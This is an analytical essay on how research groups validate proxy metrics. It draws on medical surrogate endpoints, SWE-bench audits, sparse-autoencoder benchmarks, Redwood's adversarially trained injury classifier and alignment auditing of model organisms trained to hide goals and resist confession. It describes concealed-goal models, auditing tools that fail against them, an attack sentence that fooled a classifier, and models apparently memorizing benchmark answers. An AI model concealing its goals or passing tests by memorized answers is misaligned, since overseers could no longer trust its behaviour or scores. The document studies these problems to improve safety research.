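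These comparisons are with an untrained model, so they show that the methods help, but not that the highest-scoring one is best. In a side experiment, the researchers had agents look for more unusual methods. These did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in a separate audit using simulated conversations, the unusual method audited was much better at reducing power seeking and worse at reducing flattery.

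Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to examine further, so they used the audit as the final test. The audit played no part in selecting methods. A group with less data can do the same by setting aside a small set of natural cases, choosing its method without them, and testing the chosen method on them once.

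## Measuring how well the proxy tracks the target

Testing a method on unfamiliar cases shows whether its result holds there, but not how closely the proxy tracks the target. To estimate that, a group can score a set of methods on both the proxy and the best available measure of the target, then calculate the correlation between the two, although the result is easy to misread.

### What a correlation is worth

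Suppose a group builds many lie detectors and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Put the proxy scores *P* and the target scores *T* on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud) with correlation ρ, then

T = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) ε

where ε is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to *P*. A detector with a proxy score of *p* therefore has an expected target score of

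E[T | P = p] = ρp

The best of 100 candidates has an expected proxy score of about 2.51. Multiplying this score by the correlation between proxy and target gives that candidate's expected target score. The table shows the results for 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates at three correlations.

| Candidates | Expected proxy score of the winner | Target score at ρ = 0.9 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
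| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

A group that tests 10 candidates with the best of these proxies can expect to find a better detector than a group that tests 100 with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5. The second group would need more than 200 candidates to match the first, or hundreds of billions if its proxy had a correlation of 0.2.

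These figures account only for noise (regressional Goodhart failure), so they are too optimistic if any of the other three kinds of Goodhart failure also occurs.

Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) uses the same kind of model to study drug discovery. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools improved enormously (DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster). Scannell and Bosley treat a laboratory test as a proxy for success in patients and calculate what share of the candidates that pass would work. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between the test and success in patients by 0.1 often improves this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. They suspect that many people in the field would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

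The word "often" matters because their calculations run up to ten million candidates. In the table above, a group with 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.5 can expect a target score of 1.25. Testing 1,000 candidates would raise this to 1.62, whereas improving the correlation to 0.6 would raise it only to 1.50. For a group that already has 1,000 candidates, another tenfold increase would help about as much as the same improvement in correlation, and beyond that improving the correlation helps more. So researchers who compare a few dozen detectors by hand may gain more from trying others, while a group whose AI agents test thousands should gain more from improving the proxy.

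Using several weaker tests is a poor substitute for using one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the target finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, with correlations of 0.6 with the target and with each other, find one for every 70, and a smaller share of the candidates that pass are good. Adding a second test can worsen selection if it correlates strongly with the first test but weakly with the target. Two benchmarks that agree with each other may therefore both be poor proxies.

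Scannell and Bosley also suggest that costs rose because the best disease models led to good treatments, so researchers had less reason to keep using them and moved on to diseases with worse models. Their calculations show that a small fall in correlation could have cancelled out large gains in speed, but not that this happened. Drug companies never directly measure most of the correlations involved.

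### How precisely can a group know the correlation?

Measuring the target is usually expensive, so a group may have only a few pairs of scores. Suppose it scores 10 detectors on both measures and finds a correlation of 0.6. The usual method for finding a 95 per cent interval transforms the correlation *r* from *n* pairs so that its error is roughly normal:

artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

Transforming the endpoints back gives an interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. If the group then picks the best of 100 new detectors by proxy score, that detector's expected target score could be anywhere from slightly below average to 2.24, so the data don't show whether the proxy is excellent or useless.

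With 35 pairs, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.33 to 0.78, and with 100 pairs, from 0.46 to 0.71. These intervals are too narrow if the detectors are variants of one another, because ten near-copies provide much less information than ten independent methods.

### Why correlation isn't enough

Doctors use measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size as proxies for outcomes like death, and call them surrogate endpoints. Medicine has a long record of surrogate endpoints that correlated with the target outcome and still misled people.

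Heart-attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987 at 27 clinical centres. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989 and tried up to three drugs on each. In 75 per cent of them, a drug suppressed the premature beats, at least initially. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo in the main part of the trial. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes this part as double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

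In April 1989 the CAST investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
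|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Premature beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. Yet patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die, for reasons the investigators could not establish. No study of how strongly premature beats correlate with death could have revealed this, because the harm came from the treatment. (The trial has limits of its own. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended its findings to patients with quite different heart conditions.)

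Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate would need to do better than this. A test of whether treatments affect the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome. Let λ be the death rate at a given time, *S* the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* the treatment. Prentice's two main criteria are

λ(S, x) = λ(S)

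λ(S) ≠ λ

The first condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate history, knowing the treatment adds no information about the risk of death. The second is that the surrogate carries some information about that risk. A further condition rules out cases where a treatment changes the surrogate without changing the average risk.

CAST fails the first criterion. If the death rate had depended only on premature beats, with more beats meaning more risk, the drugs should have reduced deaths. Deaths rose, so the drugs must have affected survival by some other route.

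Whether a surrogate meets the criteria depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice points out that smoking histories might be a good surrogate for comparing educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, which work by getting people to smoke less. Smoking histories would be useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent cancer in people who continue to smoke. Similarly, a benchmark that is good for comparing one family of lie detectors may not be good for comparing another that works differently.

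Even a perfect correlation can mislead. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the true outcome although the two are perfectly correlated within each group of patients. The same could happen to a company that counts written admissions like "I should lie now" as a proxy for how often its model lies. Suppose the old model tells exactly two lies for every admission and the new one tells four. For each model, the daily number of admissions perfectly predicts the number of lies. The company replaces the old model with the new one, and admissions fall from 10 a day to 8, while lies rise from 20 to 32. (All these numbers are invented.)

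### Comparing effects across many trials

Prentice's criteria are hard to verify, and according to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022), the criteria have not led to convincing claims about particular surrogates. Researchers now more commonly collect many randomised trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Buyse and colleagues call this relationship trial-level surrogacy, and distinguish it from individual-level surrogacy, in which patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the outcome.

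In breast cancer, doctors can use one surrogate to judge a patient's prospects, but researchers can't use it to choose the better drug. The surrogate is whether any cancer can be detected at surgery in patients who were given drugs beforehand. Patients with no detectable cancer have less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the surrogate accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on those events (R² = 0.03, 95 per cent interval 0 to 0.25).

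The second surrogate is how long patients with HER2-positive breast cancer survive without the disease returning. Its correlation with overall survival is 0.90 for individual patients, and in 8 trials with 21,480 patients the trial-level R² was 0.85 after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. Using this surrogate saves years, because it takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for a fifth to die.

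Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a surrogate might work for individuals but not for trials. A treatment may affect survival directly, as in CAST. Patients who were healthier to begin with may do well on both measures, which creates a correlation even if changing one doesn't affect the other. Doctors also respond to the surrogate. If they treat patients more aggressively when some cancer remains, those patients may catch up, and the original treatments will look equally good.

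More capable AI models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so a proxy and a target may correlate across models even when a method that raises one has no effect on the other. Developers also respond to proxies, for example by giving extra training to a model that fails a safety test. A research group should therefore compare changes in the two measures. It can take a dozen modifications to its detector, record how much each one changed the proxy score and the target measure, and correlate those two sets of changes. Magnusson and colleagues did something similar when they counted how often small and large models agreed about which of two datasets was better. Here *n* is the number of modifications, not conversations, so the uncertainty will be large even with thousands of conversations.

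The threshold for an acceptable correlation is a convention. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* accepts a surrogate if its trial-level R² is at least 0.6, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. A group that selects from many candidates may want a higher threshold.

A surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progresses once predicted survival with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. Those trials came from a period when doctors had only one family of drugs to offer after the first treatment failed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link may have weakened because better treatments let patients live longer after their disease progressed. A proxy validated on last year's models may also track the target less well on current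 ones.

### Validating proxies at Meta

Technology companies run far more trials than hospitals do, which makes it easier to compare effects. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to check proxies. The package tests whether the cases with known outcomes represent the population of interest, and whether the proxy is accurate for individual cases, gives the right overall estimate, and has a stable relationship to the target across experiments or periods.

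In one application, Meta wanted to know how changes to its products affected nonpayment by customers, which takes more than 60 days to observe. A machine-learning model predicted nonpayment immediately, but its predictions for individual customers were too noisy to pass the checks on precision. Across 22 experiments, with 27 comparisons between versions, the predicted effects still accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the real ones. Unlike in the first breast cancer example, the proxy was poor for individuals but good for comparing treatments, so a group that checked only individual predictions would have rejected a useful proxy.

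The proxy got the direction of the effect right in 23 of the 27 comparisons, and Meta decided to use it for judging direction but not size. That seems reasonable for decisions the company can reverse, though 4 wrong directions in 27 would be too many for some purposes. Some of the disagreement may also come from noise in the real outcome. (Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential information, but Darmon and colleagues write that the conclusions are unaffected.)

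A second application shows that how good a proxy looks can depend on which cases have known outcomes. Meta used expert reviews of about 42,000 accounts to estimate how common scams were on a messaging platform. Most of the accounts came from a queue that had already attracted suspicion, so 31.9 per cent were scams. After reweighting the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0 per cent. The three candidate proxies had looked good on the original sample, but after reweighting they caught only 17 to 32 per cent of scams, and Meta rejected all three. The 3.0 per cent estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few accounts with large weights. Lie detection has a similar problem when researchers have labels mainly for conversations that already looked suspicious.

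The package only measures statistical agreement, so it can't show why a proxy works or guarantee that the proxy will work for a new kind of change. It also flags comparisons across fewer than five experiments as unreliable, and most AI safety groups would struggle to find even five changes whose effects on the real target they know.

### When nobody knows the right answers

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a harder problem than Meta, because nobody knows which features a language model really uses. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEBench* that improvements on traditional measures, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Their suite of eight metrics, two of them new, became the standard way to evaluate SAEs.

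Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, then audited six metrics from the suite. Chanin is also one of SAEBench's creators, so this is a good example of a researcher attacking his own proxy. Without knowing the true features, it is still possible to list properties that a good metric should have:

- It tracks ground truth wherever ground truth is available.
- It improves as an SAE trains.
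- It gives nearly the same score when researchers repeat the measurement on the same SAE with a different random seed.
- It separates SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations.
- It ranks SAEs the same way when researchers change a setting that shouldn't matter.

Only the first property directly concerns tracking. A metric that measures something irrelevant could still be repeatable and separate SAEs clearly. The other properties are useful because they can expose a bad metric without ground truth. Chanin checked all five using repeated runs, synthetic data with known answers, and scores over the course of training.

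The two new metrics did worst. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as gender when guessing someone's profession. Researchers switch off the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), they train a classifier for each of several professions, switch off the features that matter most to one classifier, and check whether its accuracy drops more than that of the others. Both metrics require choosing how many features to switch off, and Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

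**Repeated runs.** Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE, so any differences in the scores were noise. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, two SAEs measured once each must differ by at least

2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

before a researcher can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that one is better. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having estimated *s* from only five runs. The best metrics need a difference of only about 0.01. TPP at its standard setting needs about 0.04, which is more than the SAE's average score of 0.025.

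Chanin obtained ground truth by using an artificial model whose activations are combinations of 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on it, with five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and measured how closely each SAE's learned features matched the real ones. He also built an oracle, a perfect SAE that contains the 4,096 most common features and activates each one exactly when it should.

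At the standard setting, SCR's rank correlation with the true quality of the 35 SAEs was 0.65. Yet the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35, so a researcher who selected SAEs by SCR score would have passed over a perfect one. A decent correlation across ordinary candidates is weak evidence that a metric can identify the best possible one, which matters more as researchers get closer to it.

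TPP had practically no correlation with true quality at the standard setting. Its correlation was higher, at 0.42, on a control test that used features the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn. This is a bad sign, because a good metric shouldn't track quality on those features.

Chanin trained four very different SAEs on a real language model and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 features switched off, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse.

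| Metric and number of features switched off | Difference needed between single runs | Rank correlation with true quality | Trend during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 | 0.03 | 0.65 | Fell for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 | 0.09 | −0.64 | Fell for all four |
| TPP, 10 | 0.04 | −0.03 | Rose for all four |
| TPP, 500 | 0.04 | 0.60 | Fell for all four |

Neither metric passes every test at either setting. In the table, TPP improved with training at the standard setting, so Chanin's statement that it gets worse with training is too broad. TPP fails at that setting because it is noisy and unrelated to quality.

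A score that falls during training isn't conclusive evidence against the metric, because training might really damage what it measures. Training mainly reduces reconstruction error, which Google DeepMind's team had stopped trusting. The case against SCR is stronger because better SAEs also scored worse on synthetic data with 500 features switched off.

### The metric that held up best

Sparse probing scores an SAE by how well a probe restricted to a few of its features can recognise a concept. At the standard setting, its scores had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 with true quality on features the SAEs could be expected to learn or combinations involving them. The most reliable version, sae-probes, tunes its classifiers more carefully than the original version in SAEBench and uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of 5.

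Although sae-probes is the best of these metrics, it has a serious weakness. It only uses an SAE's encoder, so it can't detect damage to the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a good SAE, so that each feature pointed in another feature's direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. The two discredited metrics did detect the damage, with SCR falling from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can use an SAE to change one fact in a model without disturbing others, also detected it, and its main score was much less noisy. A group could therefore use RAVEL alongside sae-probes rather than keep SCR or TPP for this purpose.

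Sparse probing scores also saturate near the maximum. On the simplest synthetic tasks, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although the SAEs' average feature similarity to the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that differ only slightly, and most of the suite's metrics were little help with this. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starting points. Of 34 scores, counting each metric's settings separately, only seven showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine others, each starting point produced a different winner. A researcher who trained each variant once and published the best would mostly have been reporting the effect of the random starting point.

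The metrics also agreed with each other much less on these variants. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. These figures are rough because each comes from ranking only four SAEs. More generally, a group should measure tracking on the kind of candidates it intends to choose between, because including a few obviously terrible methods will raise the correlation without making the proxy better at separating good ones.

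### The limits of synthetic ground truth

Tests on synthetic data give exact answers, but only about an artificial model. Chanin's model assumes that activations are sums of a few fixed features, which is also the main assumption behind SAEs. If real language models work differently, a metric could do well on the synthetic test and still give the wrong SAEs high scores. Two of the six metrics, RAVEL and the one based on written descriptions of features, couldn't be tested this way because they need real language.

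The results also depend on the details of the artificial world. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how strongly their activity varied, SCR's correlation with true quality at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variation involved only five trained SAEs, so the individual figures are unreliable. In two of the three variations, sparse probing also tracked quality on the control features, which the SAEs weren't expected to learn, with correlations of about 0.7. This suggests that sparse probing passed this control in the main experiment partly because those features were so rarely active.

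For these reasons, a failure on synthetic data is more informative than a success. If a metric scores flawed SAEs above a perfect one on data that fits the assumptions behind SAEs, researchers have little reason to trust it on messier data. A metric that passes may still have faults the test didn't expose, and Chanin accepts that even sae-probes might be misleading on real models. Similarly, when researchers test a lie detector on a model organism, missing a planted lie reveals a fault, but a detector that catches it may still miss lies that arise in other ways.

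## Deciding whether to keep, repair, replace or drop the proxy

A failed check rarely settles what to do next. If a lie detector fails on another company's models, the group that built it could stop claiming it works on those models, add lies from them to its dataset, or give up on the project. The choice depends on what failed and how much work it would take to build a better proxy.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main risk |
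|---|---|---|
| Keep the proxy and claim less | It still tracks a useful part of the target | Readers remember the original claim |
| Repair it | The fault is specific and fixable | Repeated repairs fit the test to the method |
| Replace it | The fault comes from how people built the proxy, so fixing single cases won't help | The new proxy has the same fault |
| Stop the project | Success would no longer be evidence of progress, and a better proxy would mean starting again | The group abandons a good idea because of a bad test |
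| Wait for better models | Nobody can build a reasonable proxy yet | The better models arrive with little time left to study them |
| Explore without a proxy for a fixed time | The group doesn't understand the problem well enough to choose one | Interesting work continues with nothing to check it |

Narrowing the claim usually takes the least work. Waiting is hard to choose because it gives a group nothing to publish, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team would wait before studying how to detect deception in future models that may reason in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. The team considers this problem extremely important, but it is too unsure what those models will look like to study it productively now.

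### Stop conditions and one-sided repairs

After a disappointing result, a group can nearly always find a reason to discount it, such as wrong labels or strange new conversations. Some of these reasons will be true, so a general resolution to be honest doesn't help much. If the group wrote down a stop condition earlier, it has to argue openly for changing that condition, which is harder to do without noticing than discounting a result.

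Researchers can set conditions for their test cases too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) considered 13 model organisms from a public collection as test cases for its method and registered two criteria in advance. Each organism had to show its planted behaviour on more than 50 per cent of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model, with the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 met both criteria, and the method worked on all 7.

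If the researchers had chosen the organisms after seeing the results, they could have found an excuse to drop every failure, and 7 out of 7 would mean little. The filter still limits the result to models that readily show their flaw, and a model that rarely shows it may be harder to catch.

Repairs need similar care, because people look hardest for faults in a test when their own method does badly on it. Suppose a group has 1,000 conversations, 100 of them with the wrong label, and two lie detectors that are each right 80 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. Both detectors score 74 per cent against the faulty labels. The group built detector A, so it reviews the 260 conversations where A disagrees with the label and corrects the 80 wrong labels it finds there. It misses the other 20 wrong labels because A agrees with them. A now scores 82 per cent and B 78.8, although they are equally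 good.

Every correction in this example was right, but the test still became biased towards A. After several rounds, the test could mostly reward resemblance to the group's own detector. To avoid this, the group can review a random sample that includes agreements, ideally with reviewers who haven't seen the detector's answers. It should then rerun the other detectors and the baselines, and try the repaired test on fresh conversations. The group could also decide beforehand how many repairs it will allow before it looks for another proxy.

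### Replacement: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark whose patches METR showed to maintainers, is a repaired version of the original SWE-bench (2023). The original took real problems from 12 open-source Python projects and scored models with tests they couldn't see, but some of these tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500.

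Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issues they flagged.

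They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. One project's developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark described only one but tested all three. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

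The 59.4 per cent figure applies to the difficult problems that OpenAI selected. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84 per cent. The best models scored about 81 per cent, close to the highest score they could reach without guessing or remembering what the tests required.

Some models seemed to have memorized some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. The Google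 model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one problem when given only its ID.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. The published evidence doesn't fully support this, because the company doesn't report how many problems each model had memorized. The decision to stop reporting scores still seems right, because OpenAI could have repaired the tests but couldn't have removed the answers from existing models. The verdict covers only the strongest models, and the benchmark may still distinguish a weak model from a strong one.

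The replacement soon had the same problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after a check found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but it reported no comparable audit of the new benchmark's tests. The next day, a LessWrong post titled *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* criticised the choice. A participant in the discussion later reported a full audit that had found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, and had raised this with the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

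OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company audited 731 public tasks later that year. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task specified a single space, but its hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement.

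Scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. In some cases the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. In others the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

A group that replaces a proxy should first test the replacement with the check the old one failed. OpenAI had good reason to expect the same failure again, because both benchmarks took their tests from the history of software projects. Developers write such tests to check their own changes, so the tests are a poor standard for judging someone else's solution.

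### A narrower claim: Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, publicly narrowed one of its claims in 2022. Its target was AI that never fails catastrophically, even when someone is trying to make it fail. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a proxy task of continuing stories without injuring any characters. One model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected sentences that seemed to introduce an injury. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but non-experts could easily recognise a failure.

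Contractors wrote injurious sentences that fooled the classifier, and the team trained the classifier on them, a process called adversarial training. Before any adversarial training, filtering with the classifier had already reduced the share of injurious continuations on ordinary story excerpts from about 2.4 per cent to 0.003 per cent. Afterwards the share was 0.002 per cent, too close for the team to measure a difference. Adversarial training did roughly halve the rate at which the contractors could produce failures.

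In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* admitted that the team had fallen well short of its aim and that its first blog post had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the team's attack tools and produced a sentence beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of describing an injury. The paper had cited an informal experiment in which the tools made contractors ten times faster at finding failures. The retrospective lowered that figure to two times, though Ziegler guessed that the gain would be larger for blatant failures.

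A more basic fault in the task was that a classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. A model trying its best would make the same mistake, and a larger model would have scored better without the team learning much about alignment. The catastrophes Redwood worried about require skill, such as hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false information. Ziegler suggested counting only vividly described injuries, and training the story-writing model instead of a filter. A model too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail, so the remaining failures would require some competence.

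A reader asked why the team didn't make these changes and continue. Ziegler answered that the changes would basically mean starting again, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks with automatic scoring. The team therefore kept its target and its interest in adversarial training but dropped the task.

Ziegler also declined to present the project as evidence that adversarial training doesn't work, because the team's choices could explain the weak results. For example, the team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final attack tools. Ziegler's caution seems right. The project supports the claim that a cautious filter can be very reliable on ordinary story text, but it provides little evidence about determined attacks. A stop condition such as "don't call the classifier robust if a colleague can find a blatant failure within an hour" might have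 exposed the problem before publication.

### Exploring without a proxy

A group that drops a proxy may have no replacement. In that case, Google DeepMind's team allows a period of exploration and tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers follow their curiosity during that time but stop every few days to ask what they have found. At the end, they look for an objective task that would test their insight, ideally while talking to someone outside the project. If they haven't found one, they can extend the work once, again for a fixed time, and should then move on.

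The test can be a prediction that nobody thought of at the start. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could also backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They let the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

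The two-week figure comes from the team's experience, and the team accepts that some work, such as designing new architectures, needs longer. A strict limit would also have stopped some good research. A project under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the vague question of what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. The finding led to objective tests only later, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks.

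Talking with an outsider probably matters more than the exact deadline, because an outsider hasn't spent weeks on the idea and has less reason to make excuses for it.

### Should a field steer by a shared proxy?

So far, each group has chosen its own proxy. Sam Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) proposes one for the whole field of alignment auditing, in which people search a model for hidden goals and other worrying tendencies. Marks observes that people who design model architectures know which number they are trying to improve, whereas alignment researchers often can't tell whether a project is working. He suggests building tools for AI agents that carry out audits, and measuring progress by how much the tools improve the agents' success on a standard set of model organisms.

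The idea developed from the hidden-goal experiment that Google DeepMind's team admired. Researchers trained a model to do whatever reward models rate highly, partly by giving it documents that described this goal, and then trained it to conceal the goal. Three of the four teams who investigated the model without knowing the goal discovered it. Human teams can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can play it repeatedly, so researchers can give them one tool at a time and see which ones help.

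The model in the game had some realistic features. It could correctly state its goal, and some of its bad behaviour arose without direct training. But it took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to make, and Marks describes it as less coherent than a realistic model. His team also had to develop and test its auditing agents on this one model, which he calls a "massive no-no".

In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. He thinks that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. For example, predicting which open questions in biology the theory of evolution would answer was about as hard as coming up with the theory. He also thinks it is healthy for new researchers to be unsure what to work on in such a confusing field, and would rather they tried to understand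 misalignment than optimised someone else's proxy.

Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that he was defending one particular metric and that Ngo had not explained what was wrong with it. He added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. For example, physicists demonstrated their understanding of the atom in 1945 by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

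Marks's argument is stronger than Ngo's when applied to Marks's own proposal. Nobody could have written a benchmark for the theory of evolution before Darwin, but finding hidden goals is a much narrower aim, and researchers can say roughly what success would look like. Ngo's argument is still a good reason not to make every alignment researcher work on such a benchmark. Google DeepMind's team accepts a version of his argument and thinks some of the field should pursue undirected research, because it may produce the most important insights.

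### Do the testbeds resemble the dangerous cases?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought Marks's proposal reasonable but worried that the test models may differ so much from the dangerous ones that getting better at auditing them isn't very useful. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can often uncover those secrets just by trying many prompts. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the systems that concern him most.

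For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

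The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. This tool used a second model to write many different text openings, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. With it, the agent succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

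Tools that use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the first of these groups, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. A researcher who tested only the easiest models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that results depended on the test model. An auditing agent without access to the organism's internals succeeded more often on organisms that voiced their planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

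These results make Greenblatt's worry more serious, because the best tools in AuditBench prompt the model in many ways, an approach he expects to fail on more capable systems. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods produces models most like future ones, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. Marks also wants tests based on problems that users found in released models, because techniques developed only on model organisms might work only on model organisms.

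In AuditBench, some tools that produced useful evidence in separate tests didn't help the agent, which ignored the evidence or misread it. Someone judging the tools by their output alone would have missed this. The result also supports Marks over Fabien Roger, who commented on the proposal too and thought that the agents mattered little and that most of the value lay in building good model organisms. More capable agents might make better use of the tools, though.

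### Two scoreboards

Interpretability researchers usually want to understand a model as well as change what it does, and critics of the pragmatic approach call shared benchmarks a trap for them. On a proxy task, methods that work with a model's internals compete with simple prompting, which takes less effort. If only the score counts, research that teaches people about the model loses to research that doesn't, and researchers eventually stop asking whether a method has taught them anything.

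One of the better internal tools in AuditBench was the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It can help an auditor find the right hypothesis even if some of its answers describe things that aren't in the activations. An audit that succeeded this way would be weak evidence of understanding.

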